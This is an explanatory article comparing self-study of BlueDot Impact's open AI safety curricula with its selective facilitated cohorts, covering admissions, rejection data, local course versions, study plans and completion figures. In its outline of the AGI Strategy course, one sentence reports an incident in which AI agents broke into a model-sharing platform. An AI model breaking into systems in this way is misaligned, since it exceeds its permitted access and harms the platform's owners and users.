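# BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses: self-study of the open curriculum compared with facilitated cohorts

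## What BlueDot publishes openly and what admission adds

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on preventing large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI safety) and on defending against pandemics and biological attacks (biosecurity). It publishes the readings and exercises on its website for anyone to use. It also admits some applicants to facilitated cohorts, groups of about eight people who do the same readings and meet regularly online with a facilitator who knows the field and leads the discussion. People who use the open curriculum outside a BlueDot cohort, alone or with friends, are doing self-study.

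### Origins

The courses began as an attempt to fix the problems of a reading group. In 2020, people in Cambridge, England, who were interested in AI safety had one regular meeting, where they read and discussed a paper or blog post. Newcomers could not follow and did not come back, while the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas. In November 2020, Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, talked about the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, who offered to put together a curriculum that would introduce the subject in a sensible order.

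Ten leaders of local AI safety groups from around the world tried out the curriculum between January and March 2021. Ngo led five through seven weeks of discussion, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger led the other five. After heavy revisions, EA Cambridge ran a much larger online round that summer. EA Cambridge is a local group in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The organisers had expected about 50 applications and received more than 250. They took on 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Each week, groups of about five read for about two hours and met for an hour and a half. An optional four-week project followed the seven weeks of discussion.

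According to co-founder Jamie Bernardi, this kind of demand led to the founding of BlueDot Impact in August 2022, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. In its launch announcement, BlueDot Impact argued that many capable people wanted to work on pressing problems and needed support to change careers, which it set out to provide through teaching.

The courses have had several names, and older documents and links still use the earlier ones. The first courses were called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot Impact still advertised its early 2023 course under that name. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The next name was AI Safety Fundamentals, which had a sister site called Biosecurity Fundamentals. BlueDot Impact later merged the separate websites under its own name.

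At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact kept its curriculum on a static web page, and it later admitted that staff had no idea whether students were doing the reading. By the end of that year it had built the course hub, a website where learners tick off readings as they finish them. The organisation has since grown to 20 staff and moved its headquarters to San Francisco. According to its *About us* page, it has trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million.

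### The current courses

As of late 2026, BlueDot Impact offers four cohort courses and advises most people to start with AGI Strategy. Applicants can take the same content intensively, at one unit a day, or part-time, at one unit a week.

| Course | Total hours | Length | Preparation per unit | Live time per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | 5 days or 5 weeks | 3 hours | 2 hours |
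| Technical AI Safety | 30 | 6 days or 6 weeks | 2–3 hours | 2 hours |
| Frontier AI Governance | 40 | 6 days or 6 weeks | 4–5 hours | 2 hours |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 6 days or 6 weeks | 2–3 hours | 2 hours |

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course is for engineers and researchers, and covers methods for making AI models behave as intended, testing them and keeping them under control. *Frontier AI Governance* covers the laws, policies and institutions that shape the most capable AI systems. The *Biosecurity* course assumes no knowledge of biology. People who have finished the technical course can go on to the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, where they spend 25 hours on their own project and have an hour-long weekly check-in with about eight peers and an expert. Graduates of the technical course get priority, but BlueDot also considers others who can show equivalent knowledge,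 so people who learned the material through self-study can apply.

These figures go out of date quickly. In a summary published in July 2026, BlueDot Impact listed the governance course at 25 hours and the project sprint at 30. The governance course is now 40 hours and the project sprint is 25.

Besides its cohort courses, BlueDot offers short self-paced courses that people can take alone at any time without applying. One is *The Future of AI*, a 90-minute introduction for the general public.

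### One unit from start to finish

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course has five units. In the September 2026 outline, it starts with the race to build AGI, then covers what drives AI progress, how AI could cause harm and strategies for dealing with that harm. In the last unit, participants choose a focus and plan how to contribute.

Each unit begins with about three hours of reading and writing. In the first, participants consider what is at stake, describe the future they want, and learn about problems of competition and coordination between AI developers. It ends with the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents from OpenAI broke into a platform for sharing AI models. The spring 2026 version of the unit gives an idea of the reading. BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future* set aside 45 minutes for three pieces on steering the race, including an essay arguing that nobody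 can realistically run a big AI company ethically and another on stability in the competition for AI advantage. The unit also included a 20-minute written exercise, BlueDot Impact's *What future do you want?*. The listed times in that version of the course add up to between two and three hours per unit, excluding optional work and counting only one of the four threats that participants could choose to study in the third unit.

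A self-studying reader can do all of this. Reading the full lessons requires only a free account, which also tracks progress.

Admission adds a two-hour Zoom meeting with around eight peers in each unit, according to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. There is no fixed timetable. Applicants state when they are free, and BlueDot tries to match them with a suitable group. The meetings take ten of the course's 25 hours, and about twelve of the 40 hours in the governance course, which has longer readings.

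BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) shows how those two hours might be spent. It is a public script for an earlier course on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), so AGI Strategy sessions may differ in detail. The scripted session lasts an hour and 50 minutes. Participants first spend five minutes writing in a shared document what the reading left unclear, then ten minutes reading and discussing one another's questions. Two longer activities follow, with a short break between them, and the last 15 minutes are for takeaways and feedback.

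Many of the activities follow a pattern called think-pair-share. In one, participants take five minutes to vote by gut feeling on a series of statements, such as that good AIs will protect people from bad ones. Pairs then spend ten minutes in separate video rooms, comparing votes and looking for the beliefs behind any disagreement. When the full group returns, one or two people summarise what their pair found to start a 15-minute discussion. Everyone writes down one takeaway before moving on. This order is meant to keep the discussion from being quiet, since each person has recorded an opinion and tried it out on one other person before having to speak to the group.

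BlueDot Impact's *Teach-swap-explain* describes a second activity, which BlueDot developed itself. Before the session, each participant picks a case in which an AI system did something its designers didn't want, and works out what the designers intended, what goal they gave the system and what it did instead. The participant also classifies the failure as outer misalignment, if the designers specified the wrong goal, or inner misalignment, if the system learned a different goal from the one they specified. In the session, participants with different cases pair up, and each teaches their case for seven minutes while the other asks questions. The facilitator then picks a few people to explain their partner's case to the whole group. Under the session plan, participants teach without looking at their notes, because recalling material from memory strengthens learning.

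BlueDot reports that the activity consistently gets high ratings, but gives no figures. It bases its case for the method on general principles of learning and motivation, not on a test of this exercise. It also makes a more practical argument, which is persuasive, that people prepare properly when they know somebody is about to question them. That pressure requires a second person but not BlueDot, so two friends could run the same exercise with the open materials and a timer.

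Part of the facilitator's job is to host the session. Following the session plan, they copy the activities into the group's document, put people into pairs, keep time and decide who speaks first. They do not have to design the sessions, since AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?* promises them training units before the course and a structured guide for each week. The harder part is knowing the field. In the technical course, BlueDot expects the facilitator to answer technical questions, challenge assumptions and connect the reading to current work in laboratories and research organisations. BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator Training* adds a social role, which includes helping participants build relationships and find opportunities to contribute. A self-studying group can use the session plan and the training materials, but it has to find the expertise elsewhere.

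### Open and reserved parts

BlueDot Impact publishes guidance for local groups and volunteers who want to run an independent version, which is their own course on the same curriculum. They may share and adapt the exercises, sample answers and discussion documents, subject to terms on naming and credit. BlueDot also links to its facilitator templates and invites local groups to use the course hub.

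| Part of the programme | Without a place | With a place |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and exercises | Yes, with a free account for the full content | Yes |
| Course hub | Yes, to record readings and exercises | Yes |
| Discussion documents and facilitator templates | Yes, to use and adapt | The facilitator uses them in sessions |
| Live sessions with a BlueDot facilitator | No | Yes |
| BlueDot certificate for a cohort course | No | Yes, on completion |
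| Community Slack | Does not come with the open materials | Yes |
| Introductions to employers and fellowships | Does not come with the open materials | For participants whom BlueDot singles out |
| Grants | Open to apply | Open to apply, with an advantage for Rapid Grants |
| Events | Some | Yes |

A place in a cohort gives participants access to discussions and a chance of being noticed, but BlueDot does not give them all the same career support. During the technical course, it scouts for high-potential people and introduces participants to hiring managers and the heads of fellowship programmes. BlueDot also hosts its community on Slack, a messaging service, where job leads and offers of collaboration appear every day.

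Funding depends less on admission to a course. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists four kinds of funding, none of which requires a BlueDot course. Rapid Grants pay up to $20,000 for a project, an event or time to explore an idea. Career Transition Grants, Media Grants and Seed Grants run from $20,000 to $200,000. Rapid Grants are by far the most common. BlueDot has awarded 1,359 of them, worth $4.3 million in total, or about $3,200 each on average, compared with 84 Career Transition Grants worth $5.3 million. BlueDot once restricted its rapid grants for projects to current participants and facilitators. Outsiders can now apply, but BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* says that participants, alumni, facilitators and active members of the wider AI safety or biosecurity community are more likely to succeed. BlueDot also cannot send money to applicants in two dozen countries and territories, including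 China and India.

Some of these grants also offer the contacts that a cohort is supposed to provide. Recipients of BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* get regular advice, contact with others making the same move and, where useful, introductions. Applicants need evidence of recent work and must commit full-time, so the programme suits people who are already well into the transition.

BlueDot Impact's events differ in who can attend. *Canada AI Safety*, a monthly online meetup in 2026, is open to anyone curious about the subject. *Launching the Technical AI Safety Club* is for alumni, current participants and others already in the BlueDot community. The *Community Onboarding and Networking session* in 2025 required the short Future of AI course, which takes no application. Someone who hasn't been admitted to a cohort can therefore meet people through BlueDot with some effort, but less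 consistently than a participant who meets the same eight people every week.

The AGI Strategy materials are free, but BlueDot Impact said in 2026 that applying to the course offers access to a community of people serious about contributing to AI safety, which then had more than 8,000 members. BlueDot said it also supports this community with grants and one-to-one advice, although the grants are open to people outside it too. It rejects more than half of the applications.

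In that answer, BlueDot does not claim that cohort members learn more than people who read the same texts alone. It used to put more emphasis on the group as a way of getting the work done. The organisers of the summer 2021 round listed accountability first among the programme's benefits, ahead of relationships. Looking back on 2023, BlueDot still described the discussions as a way to keep students doing the readings and exercises.

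## Studying the curriculum without a place

Some people who study BlueDot's curriculum without a place never applied, some missed a deadline, and others were rejected. By April 2026, more than half of applications to the AGI Strategy course ended in rejection. *Why not just send people to BlueDot* (Gergo, 2025), a forum post defending local courses, gives acceptance rates as of March 2025 of 28% for BlueDot's alignment course, 47% for governance, 27% for a course on the economics of advanced AI and 60 to 70% for a five-day introduction.

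### What BlueDot looks for

BlueDot puts more weight on initiative than on credentials, and has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. Li-Lian Ang wrote for BlueDot Impact in April 2026 that it wants people who are already applying for jobs, going to events, building things, writing or talking to people in the field. Their plan doesn't need to be perfect, but it should be more specific than "apply for fellowships", which appears in dozens of applications every round. Staff also use the application form to judge how someone would behave in a small discussion group.

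Some applicants want a course on topics that AGI Strategy does not cover, such as bias in hiring software or how companies can comply with AI regulation. Ang advises people to check that they care about frontier AI in particular, have a reason to take the course now and will act on it within six months.

For *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* (2024), BlueDot Impact staff had a language model sort the rejected applications from the June 2024 round, then checked random samples. In 54% of the rejected applications, the applicant was too vague about how the course would lead to useful work. In another 35%, the applicant had misunderstood what the course was for. About 5% fell into a leftover category, mostly people who had not shown relevant skills or impressive achievements. BlueDot did this after making its decisions and did not sort the accepted applications in the same way,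 so these figures don't show how common vagueness was among accepted applicants.

### What a rejection means

If BlueDot's ratings predicted who does well, a rejection would be strong evidence about an applicant. Jones (2024), who worked at BlueDot, checked this for one round of the alignment course in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*. Staff had rated each application on a five-point scale from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted people with the top two ratings, along with some rated "neutral". Jones compared the "strong yes" participants with the other participants.

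| Outcome | "Strong yes" participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |
| Impressed a facilitator enough for a recommendation | 11% | 5% |

Only the difference in recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the two groups did not really differ, a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time. Jones suspected that opposing effects cancelled out in the other rows, since the top-rated people were often keener but also busier, and some skipped the project because they already did similar work in their jobs.

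These percentages compare only people who got in. Rejected applicants had no chance to attend or submit a project, so the figures can't show whether they would have done as well. Ratings also tend to look like poor predictors within a group they helped select, because the people with the lowest ratings are missing.

Jones has much less evidence about rejected applicants. Jones looked up a few of them and concluded that BlueDot probably should have accepted them, because they had shown strong skills in their applications and their LinkedIn profiles suggested that they were now seriously trying to get into AI safety or had already done so. These few cases can't show how often BlueDot made such mistakes.

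The number of facilitators BlueDot could find also limited the number of places in this round, as it usually did. BlueDot had debated whether to prioritise giving every good applicant a place or keeping weaker applicants off the course, but in practice it rarely had the choice.

An applicant's career stage could also reduce their chance of getting a place. Undergraduates missed an average of 3.2 sessions, against 1.8 for professionals, and 27% of PhD students submitted high-quality projects. Jones therefore planned to favour professionals and PhD students in the next round, so a reliable undergraduate could miss out on a place because of other undergraduates' poor attendance.

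A rejection is therefore weak evidence about someone's ability, and may reflect the written application more. Adam, a BlueDot staff member, told Gergo that he had met rejected applicants he was excited about, and that often they were just not good at written applications. BlueDot has changed its application form and its courses since the 2024 review, so its current decisions may be better or worse than the ones Jones studied.

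### The usual advice

The usual advice to people without a place is to study the curriculum anyway, find others to discuss it with, do a project and apply again. The advice to self-study is nearly as old as the course. Ngo presented the early curriculum as something to read independently or in a group. Before the 2023 course, independent readers could also apply to join the course's Slack community, but the open materials no longer come with that offer.

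AISafety.com, a directory of AI safety resources, includes AGI Strategy in *Self-study*, its list of curricula for independent learning. A researcher commenting on Gergo's post reported sending newcomers to the BlueDot curriculum far more often than to the course itself, and thought the curriculum had become the default introductory reading. Gergo does the same, but considers a live course more useful for anyone who can get a place.

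One person who replied to a student's post on the forum LessWrong, *Asking for AI Safety Career Advice*, acknowledged that most people recommend the AI Safety Fundamentals classes as an introduction, but thought the classes might have lost their way a bit. That criticism concerns the older courses. The person recommended the career guide of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers, and AISafety.com. For technical research, they also recommended the curriculum of ARENA, a training programme in machine learning engineering.

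People may also struggle to keep going by themselves. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes learning independently as a great idea for some but "fairly tough for many", because they have less structure and mentorship. That advice is about a career that can take years of programming, mathematics and machine learning to enter, while AGI Strategy is a much smaller commitment of 25 hours.

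Employers support the advice to do a project. *Survey results* (80,000 Hours, 2025) covers responses from 38 people running AI safety organisations. BlueDot courses came first among the programmes they suggested for building skills. Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI for jobs outside technical research. 80,000 Hours did not report whether they would think the same of someone who had read the curriculum alone. Someone who self-studies therefore needs another way to show what they know, and the respondents strongly recommended publishing projects and writing.

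In a June 2026 reply to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), Ben West, who wanted to hire generalists, shared the writer's scepticism about the advice to write publicly. Even if no employer ever sees a project, it still gives the reader something specific to put in the next application.

Applying again after a rejection is worth the effort. Adam told Gergo that BlueDot often rejects people several times, then accepts them on a third or fourth application after they have improved. Self-study can be part of that improvement. BlueDot Impact noted that applicants often forget to mention independent study, blogs and research projects. One of its invented examples of a strong application is from a master's student who has read the first weeks of the curriculum, is still confused about parts of it, and wants a cohort for accountability and discussion.

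The advice works less well for people who already know the basics. One applicant who collected rejection letters from more than 20 AI safety organisations in 2026 found that almost half recommended BlueDot. That suggestion doesn't help someone who has finished BlueDot's courses, and may leave them feeling stuck. An experienced recruiter made a similar point about candidates who reach late hiring rounds, since they are probably well past introductory material. For these people, a project with outside feedback, such as BlueDot's project sprint, makes more sense than more reading.

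### Alone, with peers or in an independent version

Studying alone is the easiest way to start, but it is also the easiest to abandon because nobody notices if the reader skips a week. In a cohort, the facilitator does notice. In an August 2026 post on BlueDot Impact's blog, Chris Strahle described reminding participants to prepare two days before a session and asking anyone who can't to reschedule. Strahle used to let unprepared people listen silently, but found that this still disrupted the session and that they often came unprepared again.

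A peer reading group restores some of that pressure. Dillan, who had applied unsuccessfully to an AGI Strategy cohort, set up two reading groups for the week of 31 August to 4 September 2026. Each was due to cover one unit a day. Members would read the material alone, then meet on Zoom for an hour to discuss it and compare their answers to its questions. That comes to five hours of discussion, half of what a BlueDot cohort gets. Dillan has a non-technical background and wanted to practise facilitating, so members could not count on an expert to correct them. The rejection had delayed Dillan only briefly, and organising the groups provided an example of the initiative that BlueDot looks for in an application.

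An independent version is more formal, with its own advertising, selection and facilitator. BlueDot Impact lets almost anyone run one without asking, but sets some terms:

- The organiser must make clear who is running the course and credit BlueDot Impact for the materials. A student society can advertise a course based on AGI Strategy, but can't announce that it is running "the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course".
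- The group can issue certificates for its own course and mention the curriculum on them. It can't certify that someone completed BlueDot's course.
- BlueDot offers the materials without any warranty. It does not own many of the readings, so a group that wants to copy or translate them may need the owners' permission.
- Companies and institutions that want to run a course internally should contact BlueDot first.

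BlueDot also asks organisers to report how many people finished and whether anyone stood out, partly so it can connect promising people with opportunities. A particularly talented group with a good case for its plans can apply for money for a venue, snacks or a stipend. Participants can later apply to BlueDot in the normal way and should mention the local course, but taking it does not guarantee them a place.

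In an earlier version of this guidance from 2026, BlueDot Impact also described the option of an official cohort in the organiser's own city. BlueDot would pay the facilitator, and participants would get the usual benefits of a place. Each participant still had to pass the usual application review, so this did little for people BlueDot had already turned down. The November guidance leaves the option out.

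Two courses in Montréal are well-organised independent versions of BlueDot's. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course* meets in person for three hours on five Mondays, from 23 November to 21 December 2026, with 10 to 12 participants and a facilitator. That is 15 hours of discussion, 50% more than in a BlueDot cohort. The group estimates a total commitment of about five hours a week, which leaves two hours for preparation, compared with three at BlueDot.

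AI Safety Montréal's *Frontier AI Governance course* started on 17 November and runs for six Tuesdays. Its 12 participants spend four to five hours a week preparing and three hours in the session. In the last unit, they give each other feedback on a 30-day action and a six-month plan. Both courses are free, but the organisers select participants. They want people who will do the readings, come every week and act on what they learn, so a vague application may be rejected there too.

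The quality of local courses depends heavily on who runs them. Gergo argues for more local courses, and reports that people who had missed BlueDot's deadline or been rejected were grateful for an online course from AI Safety Hungary. But Gergo would send an experienced professional to BlueDot rather than to a group of students led by a student new to the field.

### A study plan for AGI Strategy

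Someone without a place on BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course can do the 15 hours of preparation unchanged, but has to replace the ten hours of discussion. On the part-time schedule, that is two hours a week for five weeks. Each week's two hours could be split into 15 minutes of recall, an hour with a partner and 45 minutes on a small project.

The recall exercise comes from another AI safety course. After each reading, participants spent a few minutes writing down everything they could remember before looking back at the text, according to *Reflections on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*. This immediately shows readers which arguments they don't remember.

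Learners should meet the same partner at the same time each week. Exchanging written answers the day before gives each a reason to finish the reading. The topics below follow BlueDot Impact's unit list, and the last two conversations include exercises from the governance curriculum.

| Week | Written answer | Hour with a partner | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The future you want | Compare your answers and discuss what could prevent each future | Choose a question and a publication date |
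| 2 | How AI progress could accelerate | Explain what evidence would change your forecast | Write an outline |
| 3 | Which path to harm worries you most | Question each other's weakest argument | Write a draft |
| 4 | Your assessment of the strategies | Make the best case for a plan you reject | Send the draft to someone who knows the field |
| 5 | Your plan for contributing | Criticise each other's next 30 days | Revise and publish |

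The project gets less than four hours in total, which is enough for a short post responding to one of the readings. The reader should tell the partner the publication date in the first week, because a private deadline is easy to move. The outside reader in week four matters most for catching errors, since two beginners can share a misunderstanding. The outside reader is more likely to reply to a short draft with one or two specific questions than to a general request for feedback.

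Some benefits of a cohort are harder to reproduce. A study partner offers only one other point of view, compared with about seven in a cohort. A facilitator can correct a mistake during a discussion, while an outside reader may take a week to reply or never reply. Self-study also doesn't put people in contact with BlueDot staff who are looking for candidates to introduce to employers.

The value of joining a cohort will vary. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a data annotator working through the public curriculum asked a graduate of AGI Strategy what someone would miss by studying alone. The graduate, a microbiologist working in Nigeria, said they would miss the community and the exchange of ideas and experiences, and thought the annotator would enjoy a cohort. But the graduate was still working out how useful the community was, and felt that it favoured certain kinds of people and places.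 The course had helped the graduate narrow down a project on detecting disease outbreaks in rural areas, but nobody in biosecurity had yet taken an interest in the project.

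## Self-paced courses and the case for reach

BlueDot's cohort readings prepare people for a discussion, so those who study them alone have a lot to replace. A self-paced course avoids this problem because it is designed for people learning alone. BlueDot currently advertises one such course, the Future of AI, and in 2025 it also offered an AI governance curriculum in this format.

### Courses for people studying alone

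The Future of AI course is for people who read the news and wonder what AI means for their lives. It requires no technical knowledge. According to a 2025 listing, *The Future of AI Course*, it covers how current AI systems work, why very powerful AI could arrive this decade, how it could affect work and daily life, and how to take part in shaping it. Learners watch videos, try AI tools in the browser and answer reflection prompts. They can start immediately, and the site saves their progress so they can stop whenever they like.

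BlueDot Impact advertised the course as taking two hours in June 2026 and 90 minutes by November. The two descriptions are otherwise almost identical, so it may have revised its estimate without shortening the course. Everyone who finishes gets a certificate, which BlueDot calls industry-recognized without naming anyone who recognizes it. An employer would learn little from it beyond the holder's interest in AI. BlueDot gives no user numbers for the course.

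BlueDot Impact expects applicants to its technical course to know roughly how developers train language models, and that AI progress depends on data, algorithms and computing power. They should also know about gradient descent, a method of improving a model through many small adjustments. BlueDot tells people without this background to take AI Foundations, a two-hour, self-paced course.

This is probably the Future of AI under another name. The Future of AI was the only self-paced course BlueDot Impact listed in July 2026, and it was two hours long. But BlueDot doesn't say they are the same course, and the Future of AI's advertised topics don't include gradient descent. Anyone using it to prepare for the technical course should check afterwards that they can explain the ideas above, and read more if they can't.

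The governance course was much longer. *AI Governance Course*, a 2025 listing on the Effective Altruism website, put it at about 16 hours, or two hours for each of eight weekly sections. The first three sections introduced machine learning, the catastrophic risks from AI and the difficulty of making it safe. The next three covered regulation and what to do about countries that don't regulate. One approach was for a group of cautious countries to keep a lead in AI, for example through export controls on hardware. Another was to bring more countries into the group through treaties, and to verify compliance in ways that protect privacy. The seventh section surveyed other proposals, such as slowing AI development down, and the eighth gave career advice. Learners could then spend weeks nine to twelve on a project. The course also included exercises, but the listing has no mention of a certificate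 or user numbers.

This looks like a cohort curriculum without the meetings. It kept the division into weeks to help people pace themselves. By July 2026, BlueDot listed governance only as a cohort course, so people who want to study it alone have to use that course's open curriculum, which takes 24 to 30 hours of preparation.

### A first step towards a cohort

BlueDot Impact presents the Future of AI as a starting point, not a substitute for a cohort. Its 2025 plan described three levels of courses: the Future of AI as the starter level, open to everyone; four foundational courses, including AGI Strategy; and advanced programmes on particular problems. The advice has stayed much the same. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* sends people who haven't thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI to the short course first, and its homepage recommends that course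 to anyone completely new to AI safety.

Taking the 90-minute course before applying to AGI Strategy makes sense, because AGI Strategy takes almost 17 times as long and requires participants to assess strategies and defend their views to other people. People who find that the subject isn't for them lose only an evening and don't take a place another applicant could have used, while those who enjoy it have a better idea of why they want to apply. But BlueDot hasn't published how many people go on to a cohort, and finishing the short course is weak evidence of the initiative BlueDot looks for in applicants.

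The short course has also given people a way to meet others. Attendees of BlueDot Impact's *Future of AI Community Launch* in 2025 had to have finished the short course or been accepted onto another BlueDot course.

### The argument for reach

The organisers of the summer 2021 round argued that once experts had put a curriculum together, thousands of people could use it if they were motivated enough to read it without a peer group. With eight people in each group, another 1,000 AGI Strategy participants would need 125 groups and 1,250 hours of facilitators' time in meetings alone, while the same number of people reading on their own would need none. BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI*, a week-long course in 2025, had 20 places, but anyone could make a free account and work through the curriculum individually.

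Open materials also let other people teach. BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups worldwide were using its curricula for their own courses in 2023, although it hadn't actively encouraged them. BlueDot didn't say how many people took part, but 100 groups teaching ten people each would have reached 1,000 learners, slightly more than the 900 BlueDot says it trained itself that year.

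A third benefit is that the materials attract applicants to the cohorts. In interviews for the March 2024 review, Jones found that several participants applied partly because they could look through the whole curriculum first. One called this "a massive plus". Another read the curriculum and most of the website, then found a positive discussion of BlueDot on Reddit before applying. The interviews covered only people who got in. About 51% of applications came through a recommendation and 8% through a search engine, so the open curriculum may be better at persuading people who have already heard of BlueDot than at reaching new ones.

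One person who gave career advice in AI safety reported that most of the people they spoke to did not know the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum was publicly available. Advertising could help, and it suits an open course better than a selective one. Jones found that LinkedIn advertisements for the March 2024 round produced no strong participants and that BlueDot accepted only 14% of the people who applied through them, though the numbers were small. An open course wouldn't have to turn the rest away. In 2025, ClearerThinking.org ran a paid promotion for a free online AI course beside an article by Hastings-Woodhouse that BlueDot had originally published. The promotion's description of the course closely matches the Future of AI.

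### Why cohorts stay selective

The 2021 organisers thought cohorts were still needed even with the curriculum published. They noted that many people consider cohorts better than self-paced learning because participants are more engaged, have a reason to finish the reading and get guidance from someone who knows the subject. These benefits depend on who is in the group. One person who comes unprepared can spoil a discussion for seven others, and BlueDot Impact breaks up groups with low attendance so that participants have engaged peers.

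BlueDot also judges its courses by what people do afterwards. It wants to find people who could make a very large difference and help them act, so by that measure a reader who learns a lot and then does nothing counts for little. Even the official local cohorts it offered in early 2026 couldn't go ahead if too few applicants met BlueDot's standard, according to Landes in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*.

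This is a reasonable way to use scarce facilitators, but it depends on BlueDot choosing well, and Jones's review gives reason to doubt that BlueDot always does.

BlueDot has made facilitators less scarce. For its 2022 alignment course, it found some of them by sending last-minute messages to people it knew. Two staff members spent two weeks assessing applications, and one spent another three months full-time on logistics. BlueDot later began hiring Teaching Fellows, paid facilitators who work between half-time and full-time. Each leads five to ten groups of eight, or 40 to 80 participants. Candidates must lead a mock discussion before BlueDot selects them, and fellows improve with training and practice.

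Software took over much of the remaining work, including assessing applicants against set criteria, collecting their availability and forming groups. Moving one student to another group used to take staff five to ten minutes, and participants can now do it themselves. Running a course's logistics eventually took about a fifth of one person's time. By the end of 2023, BlueDot could launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, with the same number of staff.

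But a place on a BlueDot course has become harder to get. In 2022, BlueDot made offers to 342 of 450 applicants, or 76%. By April 2026, it was rejecting more than half of applicants. Either demand grew faster than the number of places, or BlueDot raised its standard.

### How many people BlueDot has trained

BlueDot usually describes its reach by the number of people it has trained, but the figures are difficult to reconcile, even within 2026. One comes from *BlueDot Impact*, a profile on the jobs website Impactpool, and the others come from BlueDot's own pages.

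| Date | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Over 2,000 | Graduates of AI safety courses since 2022 |
| 2025 | About 5,000 | People trained |
| Spring 2026 | Over 7,000 | People trained |
| June 2026 | Over 6,000 | People trained |
| June 2026 | Over 8,000 | Alumni |
| July 2026 | Over 5,000 | Professionals trained |
| Late 2026 | Over 10,000 | People who have taken cohort courses |
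| December 2026 | 12,000 | People trained |
| December 2026 | Over 10,000 | Alumni |

Some of these differences probably come from outdated text. The July list gives BlueDot's funding as $35 million, about half of what BlueDot now reports, so its figure of 5,000 was probably out of date too. The two June figures appeared on the same page, and they can't both be current if alumni are people BlueDot has trained. The two December figures also shared a page, BlueDot Impact's description of the AGI Strategy course. They may date from different months, so dividing one by the other, which gives 83%, may not show the share of participants who graduate.

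BlueDot Impact reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. These add up to 4,800, which fits the figure of about 5,000 in 2025. But the total for the first two years is 1,300, which is 700 fewer than the 2,000 graduates BlueDot had claimed by early 2024.

The clearest definition is on the same *About us* page, where BlueDot says that over 10,000 people have taken its cohort-based courses. This suggests that the total excludes people who only took the Future of AI course or read the open curriculum. BlueDot doesn't specify there whether "taken" means finished, or whether someone who took three courses counts once or three times. The Future of AI page also mentions 10,000 people trained, but to describe BlueDot as a whole.

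So none of these figures measures how many people study alone. BlueDot could probably estimate that number from its course hub records. Until it publishes an estimate, the case for reach depends on how many people could use the materials, which may be far more than the number who do.

### AI tutors and weekly meetings

Some courses try to combine the flexibility of self-study with some of the support of a cohort. Lens Academy teaches AI safety online through individual work, an AI tutor and weekly discussions. *Reflections on Lens Academy*, written by a participant, describes its six-week introductory course, which is built around the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Participants recalled what they had read, wrote about what had confused them and which claims they doubted, then answered questions that made them explain their reasoning.

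The tutor, LensCoach, explained terms and difficult passages and gave feedback on written answers. The participant liked being able to ask a question without leaving the lesson. The founder commented that copyright had kept the book off the platform, so readers still had to switch between the two.

Lens Academy paired participants as accountability partners, who checked each week that the other had done the reading. The participant had expected this to matter little, but found it surprisingly effective because it was easier to stay disciplined when someone else expected them to be prepared. They had previously studied mostly alone, with no feedback when they misunderstood an argument. This is one enthusiastic account from someone who already thought AI safety was important, and it isn't enough to establish whether the tutor improved learning.

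A pilot at Duke University is closer to self-study. *Does AI deliver?* (Hudson, Rogers and Kunath, 2026) describes adding a chatbot to six of Duke's self-paced courses on Coursera. Learners had ungraded conversations with it and had to show that they understood the material to pass each checkpoint. In one course, they tried to resolve a philosophical paradox and had to deal with problems in their own solutions. Instructors and learners both recommended the tool, although their comments were more nuanced. Recommendations are weaker evidence of learning than test scores, and many questions in AI safety have no settled answer for a tutor to check against. Asking a chatbot for objections is still sensible. A self-studying reader could write an answer first, ask the chatbot to find problems with it, and then explain the revised version to a study partner.

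## Completion, depth of learning and careers

Reach matters less if few people finish the curriculum. BlueDot has published completion figures for its cohorts but not for self-study.

### How many participants finish

The cohort figures use several definitions of finishing. In summer 2021, the organisers counted people who attended at least three quarters of the discussions, and about 120 of the 168 participants (71%) did. BlueDot didn't track attendance in 2022. For later courses, it reported how many people still came near the end of the learning phase (the weeks of reading and discussion before participants start their own projects) and how many submitted a project.

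The table combines figures from two retrospectives by Jones (2024). *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* covers courses up to spring 2024, and *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* covers the next round.

| Course | Attended near the end of the learning phase | Submitted a project | Submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% | Not reported |
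| Pandemics, October 2023 | 62% | 25% | Not reported |
| Alignment, March 2024 | 71% or 74% | 36% | 15% |
| Alignment, June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 28% |

Jones's July and October reports give different attendance figures for March 2024. In July, Jones put attendance at 74% for session 7, the last of the learning phase, and 54% for session 8, the first of the project phase. In October, Jones gave 71% for session 8. The 71% probably also refers to the last learning session, which was the eighth if the introductory "session 0" counts, but Jones doesn't explain the difference.

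Jones put the average drop-out rate in March at 17%. Some people who stopped attending sessions in the project phase had not dropped out and were still working. Several met their facilitator one-to-one instead, or wanted to spend the time on the project.

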